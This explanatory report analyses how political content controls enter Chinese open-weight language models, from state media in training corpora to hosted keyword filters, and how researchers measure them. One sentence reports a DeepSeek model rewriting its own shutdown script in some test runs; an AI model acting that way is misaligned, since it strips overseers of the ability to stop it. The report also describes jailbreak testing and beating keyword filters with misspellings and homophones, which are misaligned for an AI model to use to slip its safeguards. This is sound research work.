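# Where political content controls enter the training of Chinese open-weight language models

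## Where a political control can sit

Many language models from Chinese developers refuse politically sensitive questions, steer around them, or reply with the Chinese government's position. The topics include the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the status of Taiwan, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and criticism of Communist Party leaders. A political content control is anything that produces this behaviour, whether in the model or in the service around it. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. The location of a control matters for these models because anyone with enough hardware can run them without using the developer's service.

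Asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989?", DeepSeek's official app may show an apology while a copy of the same model on a private machine with no internet connection gives an account of the killings. The app sends the question to the company's servers, where other programs can inspect the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user reads it. The private machine runs only the model's weights and a general-purpose program for loading them.

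If the private copy refuses, at least one control is in the weights. A refusal in the app could come from the weights or from software outside the model. If the app blocks a question that the private copy answers, software outside the model blocked it, though the weights may still hold controls that a different question would trigger. These inferences assume that both run the same model on the same input, but an app may run a newer version, add hidden instructions to the conversation or let the model search the web.

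### From training text to hosted service

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model and adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the tokens of the corpus. The resulting base model continues text but does not consistently answer or decline questions. How it describes an event depends on which accounts were in the corpus and how often each appeared.

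Everything the developer does after that is post-training, which mainly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same calculation to example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. If the examples include questions about Tiananmen with a stock reply, the model will probably give that reply when asked about Tiananmen. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a reward r(x, y), and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π is the model in training, π_ref is the earlier model and β is the weight of the penalty.

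A program can score answers to mathematics problems by checking the result, but conduct is usually scored by a second model, which the developer has trained on answers ranked from better to worse. A harmlessness reward is a score of this second kind that favours answers the developer considers safe. If the people or models doing the ranking put a refusal above a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, reinforcement learning will push the model towards refusal, including on questions whose answers nobody ranked. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and sometimes publish one or two of them.

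Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that SFT and RL from human feedback update the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skill, rather than adding a removable safety layer over a neutral core. A user therefore cannot remove a political control introduced by either method by deleting a separate file. However, further training or direct edits to the parameters can still change the control.

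The developer then freezes the weights and builds a service around them. According to Lin, the service adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) and may run the user's message through an input filter and the model's answer through an output filter before displaying it. Here, a deployment filter is any software outside the model that blocks prompts or withdraws answers. It stays on the company's servers when someone downloads the model.

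### Four points of entry and what each predicts

A political content control can enter through the pre-training text, the SFT examples, the RL reward or the deployment filter. The downloaded weights, the base model if the developer has published it, and any distilled students help to tell these four apart, because each leaves different traces. Distillation trains a smaller student model on answers generated by a larger teacher model, without using the teacher's corpus or reward.

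| Entry point | Downloaded weights | Base model | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Control present | Control present, as official wording or missing facts when the model continues a text | Weak or absent, unless the teacher's answers touch the topic; the student keeps the knowledge of its own base model |
| SFT examples | Control present, often in near-identical wording however the user phrases the question | Control absent | Present if the teacher's answers include controlled ones |
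| RL reward | Control present, probably in more varied wording, and weaker or absent in a checkpoint from before RL | Control absent | Present on the same condition as for SFT |
| Deployment filter | Control absent | Control absent | Absent, unless the teacher's answers came through the filtered service |

Some of these expectations are uncertain, including those about the base model. Web text now contains a great deal of chatbot output, some of it from models with political controls, and developers often mix question-and-answer data into the later part of pre-training. A base model can therefore produce a refusal or a party slogan that no one at the company meant to teach it. Prompting a base model also takes care, because it may continue a bare question with more questions. A tester has to write the opening of an article or a transcript for the model to continue, and the style of that opening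 influences the result.

SFT and RL are the hardest stages to tell apart. Both are applied after pretraining, and both can produce refusals as well as official statements. Stock wording suggests SFT, which trains the model on sentences the developer wrote or selected, but RL can also produce it if one phrase keeps scoring well. Telling the two apart conclusively requires a checkpoint saved between them or the developer's own account of its data. DeepSeek has published more of this material for R1 than most developers have for any model.

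A student model's refusals are evidence of the teacher's influence only when compared with those of the model the student started from. If that model already refused the question before distillation, the teacher may have contributed nothing to the refusal.

The four controls can be combined. A company might filter its corpus, train refusals into the model and add a keyword filter. A user of the official app would then see only the effect of whichever control acted first.

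### The Chinese rules

Chinese regulation gives a developer reasons to use all four. The main regulation is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that, among other things, incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act both outside the weights, by no longer generating or transmitting it, and inside them, by correcting the model through further training. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion.

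Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, and the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes this exclusion as explicit. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface (API) as a service. No article mentions publishing model weights for download.

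The numbers are in two technical texts. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released TC260-003 on 29 February 2024, and it was in place when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax are among the companies that helped draft the successor.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires providers to sample every source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and to reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Providers must then filter what remains. Human checkers must review a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus and find at least 96 per cent of them free of 31 listed risks. Automated checks must cover a sample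 of at least a tenth of the corpus and find at least 98 per cent of it free of the same risks. Eight of the 31 are classed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to subversion, separatism and harm to the image of the state. Many of the others, such as copyright infringement and age discrimination, have little to do with politics. The document also bars providers from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, which on its face would exclude much foreign reporting on the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

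To test the model's answers, providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the risks. The test examines "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing, so an output filter cannot help a developer pass. The control has to be in the weights, or at least in the instructions the model receives. When monitoring finds a fault, the document requires providers to fix it by instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because it lists both methods, readers cannot tell from the rule which of them a given company used.

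Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300. The second contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of the same size. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declines everything connected with Chinese politics would fail. It is safer for a developer to train the model to answer such questions in acceptable terms. A fall in refusals from one version to the next may therefore reflect better compliance without greater openness.

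The successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps these thresholds but moves the 95 and 5 per cent refusal rates into an appendix of reference methods. The 90 per cent requirement stays in the main text. The new text suggests safety fine-tuning on specially annotated data, among other measures. It drops both the ban on training with blocked information and a clause that required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. That clause had given developers of open-weight models a commercial reason to make the weights themselves compliant, because Chinese customers could not otherwise build public services on them.

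Like its predecessor, the standard requires providers to screen user input with keywords, classification models or other means. Companies offering services that run a model on the user's device must include a security module with a regularly updated keyword library. Model weights downloaded on their own from a model-sharing site don't include this module. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how far Chinese authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how intensely companies compete and how often they update their models.

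None of these texts regulates the publication of weights itself, but they affect the weights indirectly, because a company that offers a public chatbot in China has to make its model pass the tests and then usually publishes that same model. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) similarly describes unusually well-developed political censorship rules for services hosted in China, and "some degree of political discipline" in the weights at release.

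Two months later, regulators also addressed publication itself, though through export law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, according to a ministry spokesperson in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Models with 2 trillion parameters or more could be restricted; Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to a state-media account in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

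The draft is lenient towards open release. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that open-sourcing would qualify for automatic licensing and that technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Foreign customers' access through an API or an app would not count as a technology export. This coverage is almost the reverse of that of the Interim Measures, which govern the hosted service but not the downloadable file. The purpose also differs, since the ministry's explanation concerns malicious code, attacks on critical systems and loss of control, and does not mention political answers. DeepSeek's own risk policy of 3 December 2026 makes a similar distinction, requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

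### What researchers count

Published rates of "censorship" for the same model can differ several times over, largely because researchers count different things. Five behaviours recur in the literature:

- A refusal openly declines the question.
- A template answer is a stock statement of the official position that does not address the question asked. A question about deaths in 1989 might bring a paragraph on the Party's commitment to the people.
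- An evasion neither declines nor answers. The model describes the architecture of Tiananmen Square, or proposes another subject.
- An official narrative is the government's or Party's account of the matter, either as a template or in the model's own words. It may answer the question fully and fluently.
- A blocked output is the work of a deployment filter: an error message, or an answer that the service withdraws.

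A hosted model given 100 sensitive questions might refuse 20, give template answers to 15, evade 10, present the official account in its own words for 20 and answer 30 directly, while the service blocks the other 5. A researcher who counts only refusals would report 20 per cent. Including template answers would raise the figure to 35 per cent, and including everything except direct answers would raise it to 70 per cent. If the model ran on a private machine, the 5 blocked questions would each move into one of the other groups, and all three figures could change.

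The choice of measure also affects what a study can show about the stage at which a control enters training. A deployment filter produces blocked outputs but does little to explain a fluent official narrative. Such a narrative might come from pre-training, SFT or RL, while a plain refusal is more likely to come from post-training. A single score that combines blocked outputs, refusals and official narratives loses this information.

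*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) uses a score of this kind. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and in English. An answer passes only if it contains none of a list of official phrases, shows no sign of evasion and acknowledges that the Republic of China governs itself. Server error codes count as evasion. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. A score of zero could mean ten refusals, ten recitations of Beijing's position or a mixture. An answer that only called Taiwan's status disputed would also fail.

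Three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and Ko reads this as a sign of intentional training to spread Beijing's narratives abroad. The data are too weak to support that reading. The gap is one question for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four for DeepSeek Chat. Even if all four of DeepSeek Chat's answers changed in the same direction and no others changed, an exact test on the paired answers gives a probability of 0.125 for a split that lopsided by chance. The study also has no base model or earlier checkpoint for comparison, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the gap or whether anyone intended it.

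### What can distort a comparison

The choice of questions often biases measurements of refusal. Some researchers build a test set by trying many prompts on one model and keeping those it refuses. That model's refusal rate on the set is then close to 100 per cent by construction, and other models look less restricted because nobody searched for the questions they refuse. Models also usually choose at random among probable next tokens, so a model may answer a question it refused before. On a second run, the original model will therefore appear to refuse less, and if someone has retrained it in the meantime, the retraining will seem to be the cause.

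Language can change the result because a model learned from different texts in each language, and most of its SFT examples may have been in one language. A finding in English therefore does not carry over to Chinese. Translation can also introduce loaded terms. "The June Fourth incident" and "the Tiananmen massacre" refer to the same events but point a model towards different sources.

The same model can give different answers depending on which company hosts it. Ko accessed all 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosting companies, which for an open-weight model may include the developer itself. A researcher who does not record which company answered cannot rule out that the host filtered the answers. Guardrails added by a provider can have a large effect. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a different behaviour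 and found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

System prompts can also cause problems without blocking anything. An instruction to obey local law, or to be frank and uncensored, can change whether a model refuses or answers, even though the weights stay the same. Local software may add a default system prompt that the user never looks at, so running the model on a private machine does not by itself remove this problem.

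People who run large models at home usually run quantized copies, which store each parameter in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes every probability the model computes. This makes no visible difference for most questions, but it can change whether the model refuses when refusing and answering are almost equally likely. A difference between an official service and a quantized local copy might therefore come from rounding rather than a filter. To rule out rounding, both sides of the comparison need to use the published weights at their original precision.

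Finally, researchers have to classify the answers, and when there are thousands, they often use another language model as the judge. A judge instructed to detect refusals will count a polite and complete official narrative as an answer. If the judge has political controls of its own, it may not identify the narrative as official, or may decline to rate the text at all. Keyword lists produce false positives, such as flagging an answer that quotes Beijing's claim about Taiwan in order to dispute it. A study can help readers estimate the judge's error by reporting how often it agreed with human raters, separately for each behaviour and each language.

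## DeepSeek's hosted service and its filters

In its official services, DeepSeek runs a filter around R1 that it calls a risk control system. The company describes the filter in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

### The documented system

After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a predefined list of keywords. If it finds a match, it flags the conversation, attaches review instructions to the question and answer, and sends it all to DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model released in December 2024. V3 writes a short risk analysis and lists the numbers of any safety standards the answer violates, or returns −1 if it violates none. The system then decides whether to retract the answer.

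When this system retracts an answer, R1 has already written it, and the user may have read part of it. A question without a listed keyword never reaches V3, however sensitive the answer.

Most of the eleven standards in the review instructions concern general matters such as violence, crime, privacy and unsound medical or financial advice. Standard 2, "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". DeepSeek does not specify the locality. If it means China, the standard includes the content bans of the Interim Measures, which could cover almost any sensitive political topic. V3 receives no list of forbidden positions, so it has to apply the standard using what it learned about Chinese rules in training. A political control in V3's weights could therefore affect which of R1's answers a user gets to keep.

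Standard 8 forbids teaching users "how to bypass network restrictions or access restricted information", which in China would include ways around the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites. Standard 5 could also apply to political answers, because it forbids creating "extreme social division", "denying existing regulations" and explaining the significance of cults, a label that Chinese authorities apply to the Falun Gong movement.

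DeepSeek names no political event, leader or territory in the standards. It has not published the keyword list, which it describes only as common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios". Its in-house safety test has 28 categories, including "Threats to National Security" but nothing on political speech. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* gives a possible reason: Chinese companies are liable for illegal content, yet some topics, such as the 1989 massacre, cannot appear on any public list because the government wants people to forget them. DeepSeek may have political terms in its private list, or a separate political filter that it left out of the supplement, but the supplement alone is not evidence for either.

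### R1 with and without the filter

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without risk control on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. It also combined its own questions with jailbreaks, instructions meant to get a model to ignore its safety training.

| Test of R1 | Without risk control | With risk control |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 |
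| DeepSeek's questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek's questions: rejections | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| With jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| With jailbreaks: rejections | 1.9% | 87.3% |

These tests measure general safety rather than political control, but they show how much a hosted service can differ from the weights it runs. Under jailbreaks, R1 rejected about one question in fifty on its own and almost nine in ten behind the filter, so someone who tested only the service would badly misjudge the model.

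DeepSeek-AI attributes R1's low HarmBench score to requests involving intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and reports strong results in other areas of safety. It also counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response, so blocking a harmless question could never lower the score.

On DeepSeek's own questions, the filter reduced unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but increased rejections by 21.7. The share of answers rated safe and informative therefore fell by 5 points, from 69.2 to 64.2 per cent. A political filter built the same way would probably also remove some answers that broke no rule.

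### Blocking of political questions in five services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how five hosted services handle political questions: DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu-Chat. The DeepSeek service was running V3, not R1. The team worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive queries, and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they submitted all 240 versions to each service five times, with web search available, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

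A script typed each query into a new chat and saved what the page displayed, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server. Chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so the traffic can contain text that the page later hides. The researchers could compare the two records to tell whether a service had blocked the query on input, during or after the web search, or during output.

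The table gives the number of queries that each service blocked in at least one run, out of 80 per language.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common type of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Input (74%) |
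| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Input (89%) |

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query on input, it did so in all five runs. The filters appeared to work on keywords. Every blocked query contained a word or combination of words that was enough to trigger the block, and the researchers got all of the queries through by altering those words, for example with misspellings or Chinese homophones. In Chinese, all four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", the most popular test question for a Chinese model, before it reached the model. They also blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a coded name for 4 June.

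The input filters also differed by language. Qwen's service blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in Chinese. A tester who saw only the final replies might have thought that Alibaba had trained the model differently in the two languages. Ko's comparison of English and Chinese answers about Taiwan may also reflect filters rather than training, because Ko counted server errors as evasion.

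Output blocking was much less regular. Counting each service and language separately, 349 queries led to at least one output block, but only 29 did so in all five runs. This would be expected if the filter reacts to the answer, because the model words its answer differently each time. "Who is the leader of China?", which can't be answered correctly without naming Xi Jinping, was an exception on DeepSeek. The service withdrew its answer in at least four of five runs in every language.

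DeepSeek withdrew answers 143 times, across 70 queries. The paper's text describes these as input blocks, but that must be an error, because 143 is 62.2 per cent of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, and 62.2 per cent is the paper's figure for output blocking.

By the time DeepSeek or Qwen withdrew an answer, the browser had usually received nearly as much text as in a normal answer. Kimi tended to stop earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and hid most of it on the page. In one case Qwen's server sent two sentences identifying Xi as China's leader and describing his offices, while the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. In another example, from slides by the researchers' laboratory, Censored Planet, an answer about mass surveillance described arbitrary detentions of Muslims in Xinjiang and referred to Human Rights Watch before a similar warning replaced it.

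DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked some queries after the search had returned results but before any answer began. Kimi did this 121 times across 30 queries, or in about four runs out of five for each query. Baidu-Chat did it 69 times across 28 queries, and stopped 38 other times before sending any results. When a block came after the search, the browser had already received the links, including some to sites that China blocks.

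DeepSeek's hosted service blocked answers more often when it searched the web. Ablove and colleagues report that it let through 22.4 per cent of answers after a completed search, compared with 88.3 per cent when it skipped the search. Web pages may have brought sensitive words into the answers, but the service also determined when to search and may have searched more often for sensitive questions.

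DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement describes only a review of answers after the model has written them, but in March 2025 the hosted service stopped some queries before the model had written anything and interrupted other answers partway through. DeepSeek may have changed the system, or the supplement may describe only part of it.

The filters also applied to users abroad. In February 2025, the team ran further tests from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found that the same mechanisms blocked content and filtered input just as consistently.

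### Telling a filter from the weights

An answer that appears and then vanishes is the clearest sign of a filter, because the model must have written the answer before it was removed. A refusal that stays on the page is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's input blocks came with no warning and looked just like refusals by the model. Doubao displayed "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as an ordinary reply. Ablove and colleagues identified this message as a block partly because a pop-up suggested changing the subject and the sentence arrived all at once instead of in pieces.

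They also found refusals with no sign of a block, and attributed them to the models' training. DeepSeek replied 36 times with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a line about being a helpful and harmless assistant. One query that prompted this reply was about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which ended in famine. Across the services, queries that drew this kind of refusal did so in about three out of five runs on average. This inconsistency is more likely to come from a model than from a keyword filter, which would have caught the same question every time. The fixed wording could come from SFT or from a server inserting a stock sentence, so the test would need repeating with the same weights hosted elsewhere.

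DeepSeek's API gives programmers more explicit signals. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, every response includes a reason for ending. "Stop" means that the model finished normally or reached a stopping point set by the programmer, and "content_filter" means that DeepSeek's filters removed content. DeepSeek already documented the same signal in June 2024, seven months before it released R1.

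The current API also has an optional "basic risk control" setting for both input and output. When it is on, DeepSeek counts the tokens the safety review uses, which suggests that a language model does the reviewing, as in the supplement. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) entry for 13 November lists safety among the app functions the company was opening to developers. The app and the API can therefore treat the same answer from the same model differently.

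Alibaba's filter is on by default. According to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, all API requests are automatically moderated, and a blocked request returns the error "data_inspection_failed", often with a message specifying whether the input or output was blocked. Alibaba Cloud explains in its Chinese documentation that this error means "Green Net" (绿网) has intercepted suspected sensitive content. The error shows where the block happened but not whether politics was the reason. The absence of such an error proves little about other services, since Doubao sent no explicit error.

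The most useful comparison is between the developer's service and an independent host running the same weights. In early 2025 a blogger tried something close to this with a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, testing each on a laptop, on its developer's official chat site and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France. The blogger asked two questions, one about events in China in 1989 and one about whether Xi is a good president. The test produced only twelve answers, one for each combination of question, model and setting.

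On the laptop, both models answered both questions. On the official sites, DeepSeek declined both, while Qwen answered the question about 1989 but returned an error for the one about Xi. The blogger concluded that the censorship happened in the cloud.

The Nebius results support this for Qwen, which answered both questions there, but count against it for DeepSeek, which refused the 1989 question and answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of the state news agency Xinhua. DeepSeek's own filter was not running on Nebius, so the refusal probably came from the weights, unless Nebius had added a filter or instructions of its own. The laptop also ran an older model, DeepSeek-V2, when V3 was already out, so its answers could not show what the newer weights contained.

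A comparison in Fortune (2025) has the same problem. Its reporters ran an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on a MacBook, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs that the online R1 had not. The two models have different weights, so the contrast is not evidence of a filter. Some early evidence pointed away from a filter. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes a user whose local copy of DeepSeek repeated official propaganda, which a filter on the company's servers could not have caused.

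### What hosted answers can show about training

When a service blocks a question on input, the tester cannot tell how the model would have answered. A withdrawn answer shows that the model generated that text at least once instead of refusing, but the facts in it may have come from a web search rather than from training. A refusal with no sign of a block suggests that the weights are the cause, although a hidden system prompt could also produce it.

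None of these observations identifies a training stage. A hosted service normally offers only the finished model, so testers cannot compare it with the base model or a checkpoint from before RL.

Hosted data are also a poor guide to how much each control contributes. DeepSeek's service produced 230 blocks and 36 stock refusals, but the input filter removed some of the questions that the model was most likely to refuse, including the one about Tiananmen. Ablove and colleagues also did not count evasions or official narratives. They give one example from Qwen, which was asked in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. It called his removal a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four.

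Nor does a strong filter mean that a developer left the weights alone, since TC260's test disregards output filters.

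## State media in pre-training data

A language model could repeat the Chinese government's account of an event even if its developer never deliberately trained it to. Censorship limits what Chinese newspapers and websites publish, developers crawl those sites for pre-training text, and the model learns to predict that text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues), published online in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six studies that tested this route.

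### Counting state media in a web corpus

Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so the researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They compared each of its 189.5 million Chinese documents with news articles scripted by the state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app.

The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes the method. Software counted every run of five consecutive words in each document and stored the counts as a vector. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against either body of text. Two articles of equal length with no repeated five-word runs score 0.2 if they share a fifth of those runs, which is very unlikely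 to happen by chance. The method finds reposts and long quotations but misses articles that give the official account in different words.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. That is 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia, and 16 times the share from the Chinese internet company Baidu. The rate was far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24 per cent for keywords about plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Zuckerman writes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that state media documents were far more common than those from any other Chinese-language source. A comparison with Wikipedia and Baidu cannot support a claim about every source, and more than 98 per cent of the documents did not match.

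Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the study, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that other sites copy official wording so widely that it blends in with everything else online. A developer therefore could not keep it out of the training data just by excluding the websites of state newspapers.

CulturaX is not the corpus of any particular chatbot, so the team tested whether commercial models had been trained on similar text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases and counted how often they produced the second half. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for general Chinese web text. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. A model that can complete a slogan was almost certainly trained on text containing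 it, though it may never use the slogan in an answer.

### Training a model on more of it

The team measured the effect on answers with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), they picked it because its training data had included little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and a judge compared its answers with those of a baseline model without the extra pre-training. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

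After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer to nearly 80 per cent of the questions in Chinese. Other state media had a smaller effect and general Chinese text the smallest, but all three shifted answers in the government's favour. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with the training text.

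The researchers also asked, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The baseline model replied that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. After extra training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model replied that China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". This reply answers the question directly with an official narrative, and the extra training included no instructions to avoid any topic.

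The experiment is good evidence of causation because the researchers chose the text and kept the starting model the same, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The experiment also used 6,400 state media documents in a row, whereas 6,400 random Chinese documents would include about 105 that match state media at the rate found in CulturaX. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could have offset them.

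### Answers in Chinese and English

If Chinese training text is more favourable to the Chinese government than English text is, a model should answer the same question more favourably in Chinese. The original audit tested this prediction on commercial models. The judges chose the Chinese answer as more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus.

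GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude Opus judged the Claude models', so each judge rated its own company's models. Nine human annotators, who did not know which answer came from which language, reached a similar result. They rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, their ratings did not differ meaningfully from chance, so GPT-3.5 was not just generally more positive in Chinese.

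These models were old by the time the paper appeared, and the team repeated the audit on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two from DeepSeek. *Model Audit* explains that they asked each model 828 questions about six countries in both languages, used machine translation so that a judge could read both answers in the same language, and averaged the verdicts of six judges. They dropped any question that a model refused in either language, so the results cover only the content of answers, not refusals. All nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese.

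OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to pass TC260's tests, and nobody has shown that they trained their models to defend the Party. As Zuckerman points out, government orders cannot explain the results for Claude or ChatGPT, even if people might expect such orders at DeepSeek. The more likely cause of the American models' pro-government leaning in Chinese is the Chinese text on the open web, which Chinese developers also crawl. A Chinese model would therefore probably lean somewhat pro-government in Chinese even if its developer had done no political post-training.

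The pattern also holds beyond China. Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that the less free a country's press was, the more models favoured its government in the country's own language relative to English. In the repeat with newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between this difference and press freedom. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages, so the correlation alone is not enough to establish the cause.

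American post-training may also contribute. According to Osmonbekov, Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, one of them from DeepSeek, to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal law or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch. General training against helping with illegal acts could produce such refusals without any political instruction.

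The Board varied the country but not the language, so its findings do not directly explain why answers differ between Chinese and English. A model might still treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the user lives under Chinese law, and answer more cautiously. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence that training text influences answers, because the researchers changed only the text.

Shared web text does not seem to fully explain the answers of DeepSeek's newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differed little between English and Chinese because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compared all nine models using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how likely each model is to give a more favourable answer than another. V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance, of giving a more favourable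 answer than an average model. Post-training could explain this, as could a corpus with much more official text than the American companies use.

### What DeepSeek discloses about its corpus

R1 and the chat model V3 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company used only plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It added no synthetic data (text generated by a model for training), but observed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

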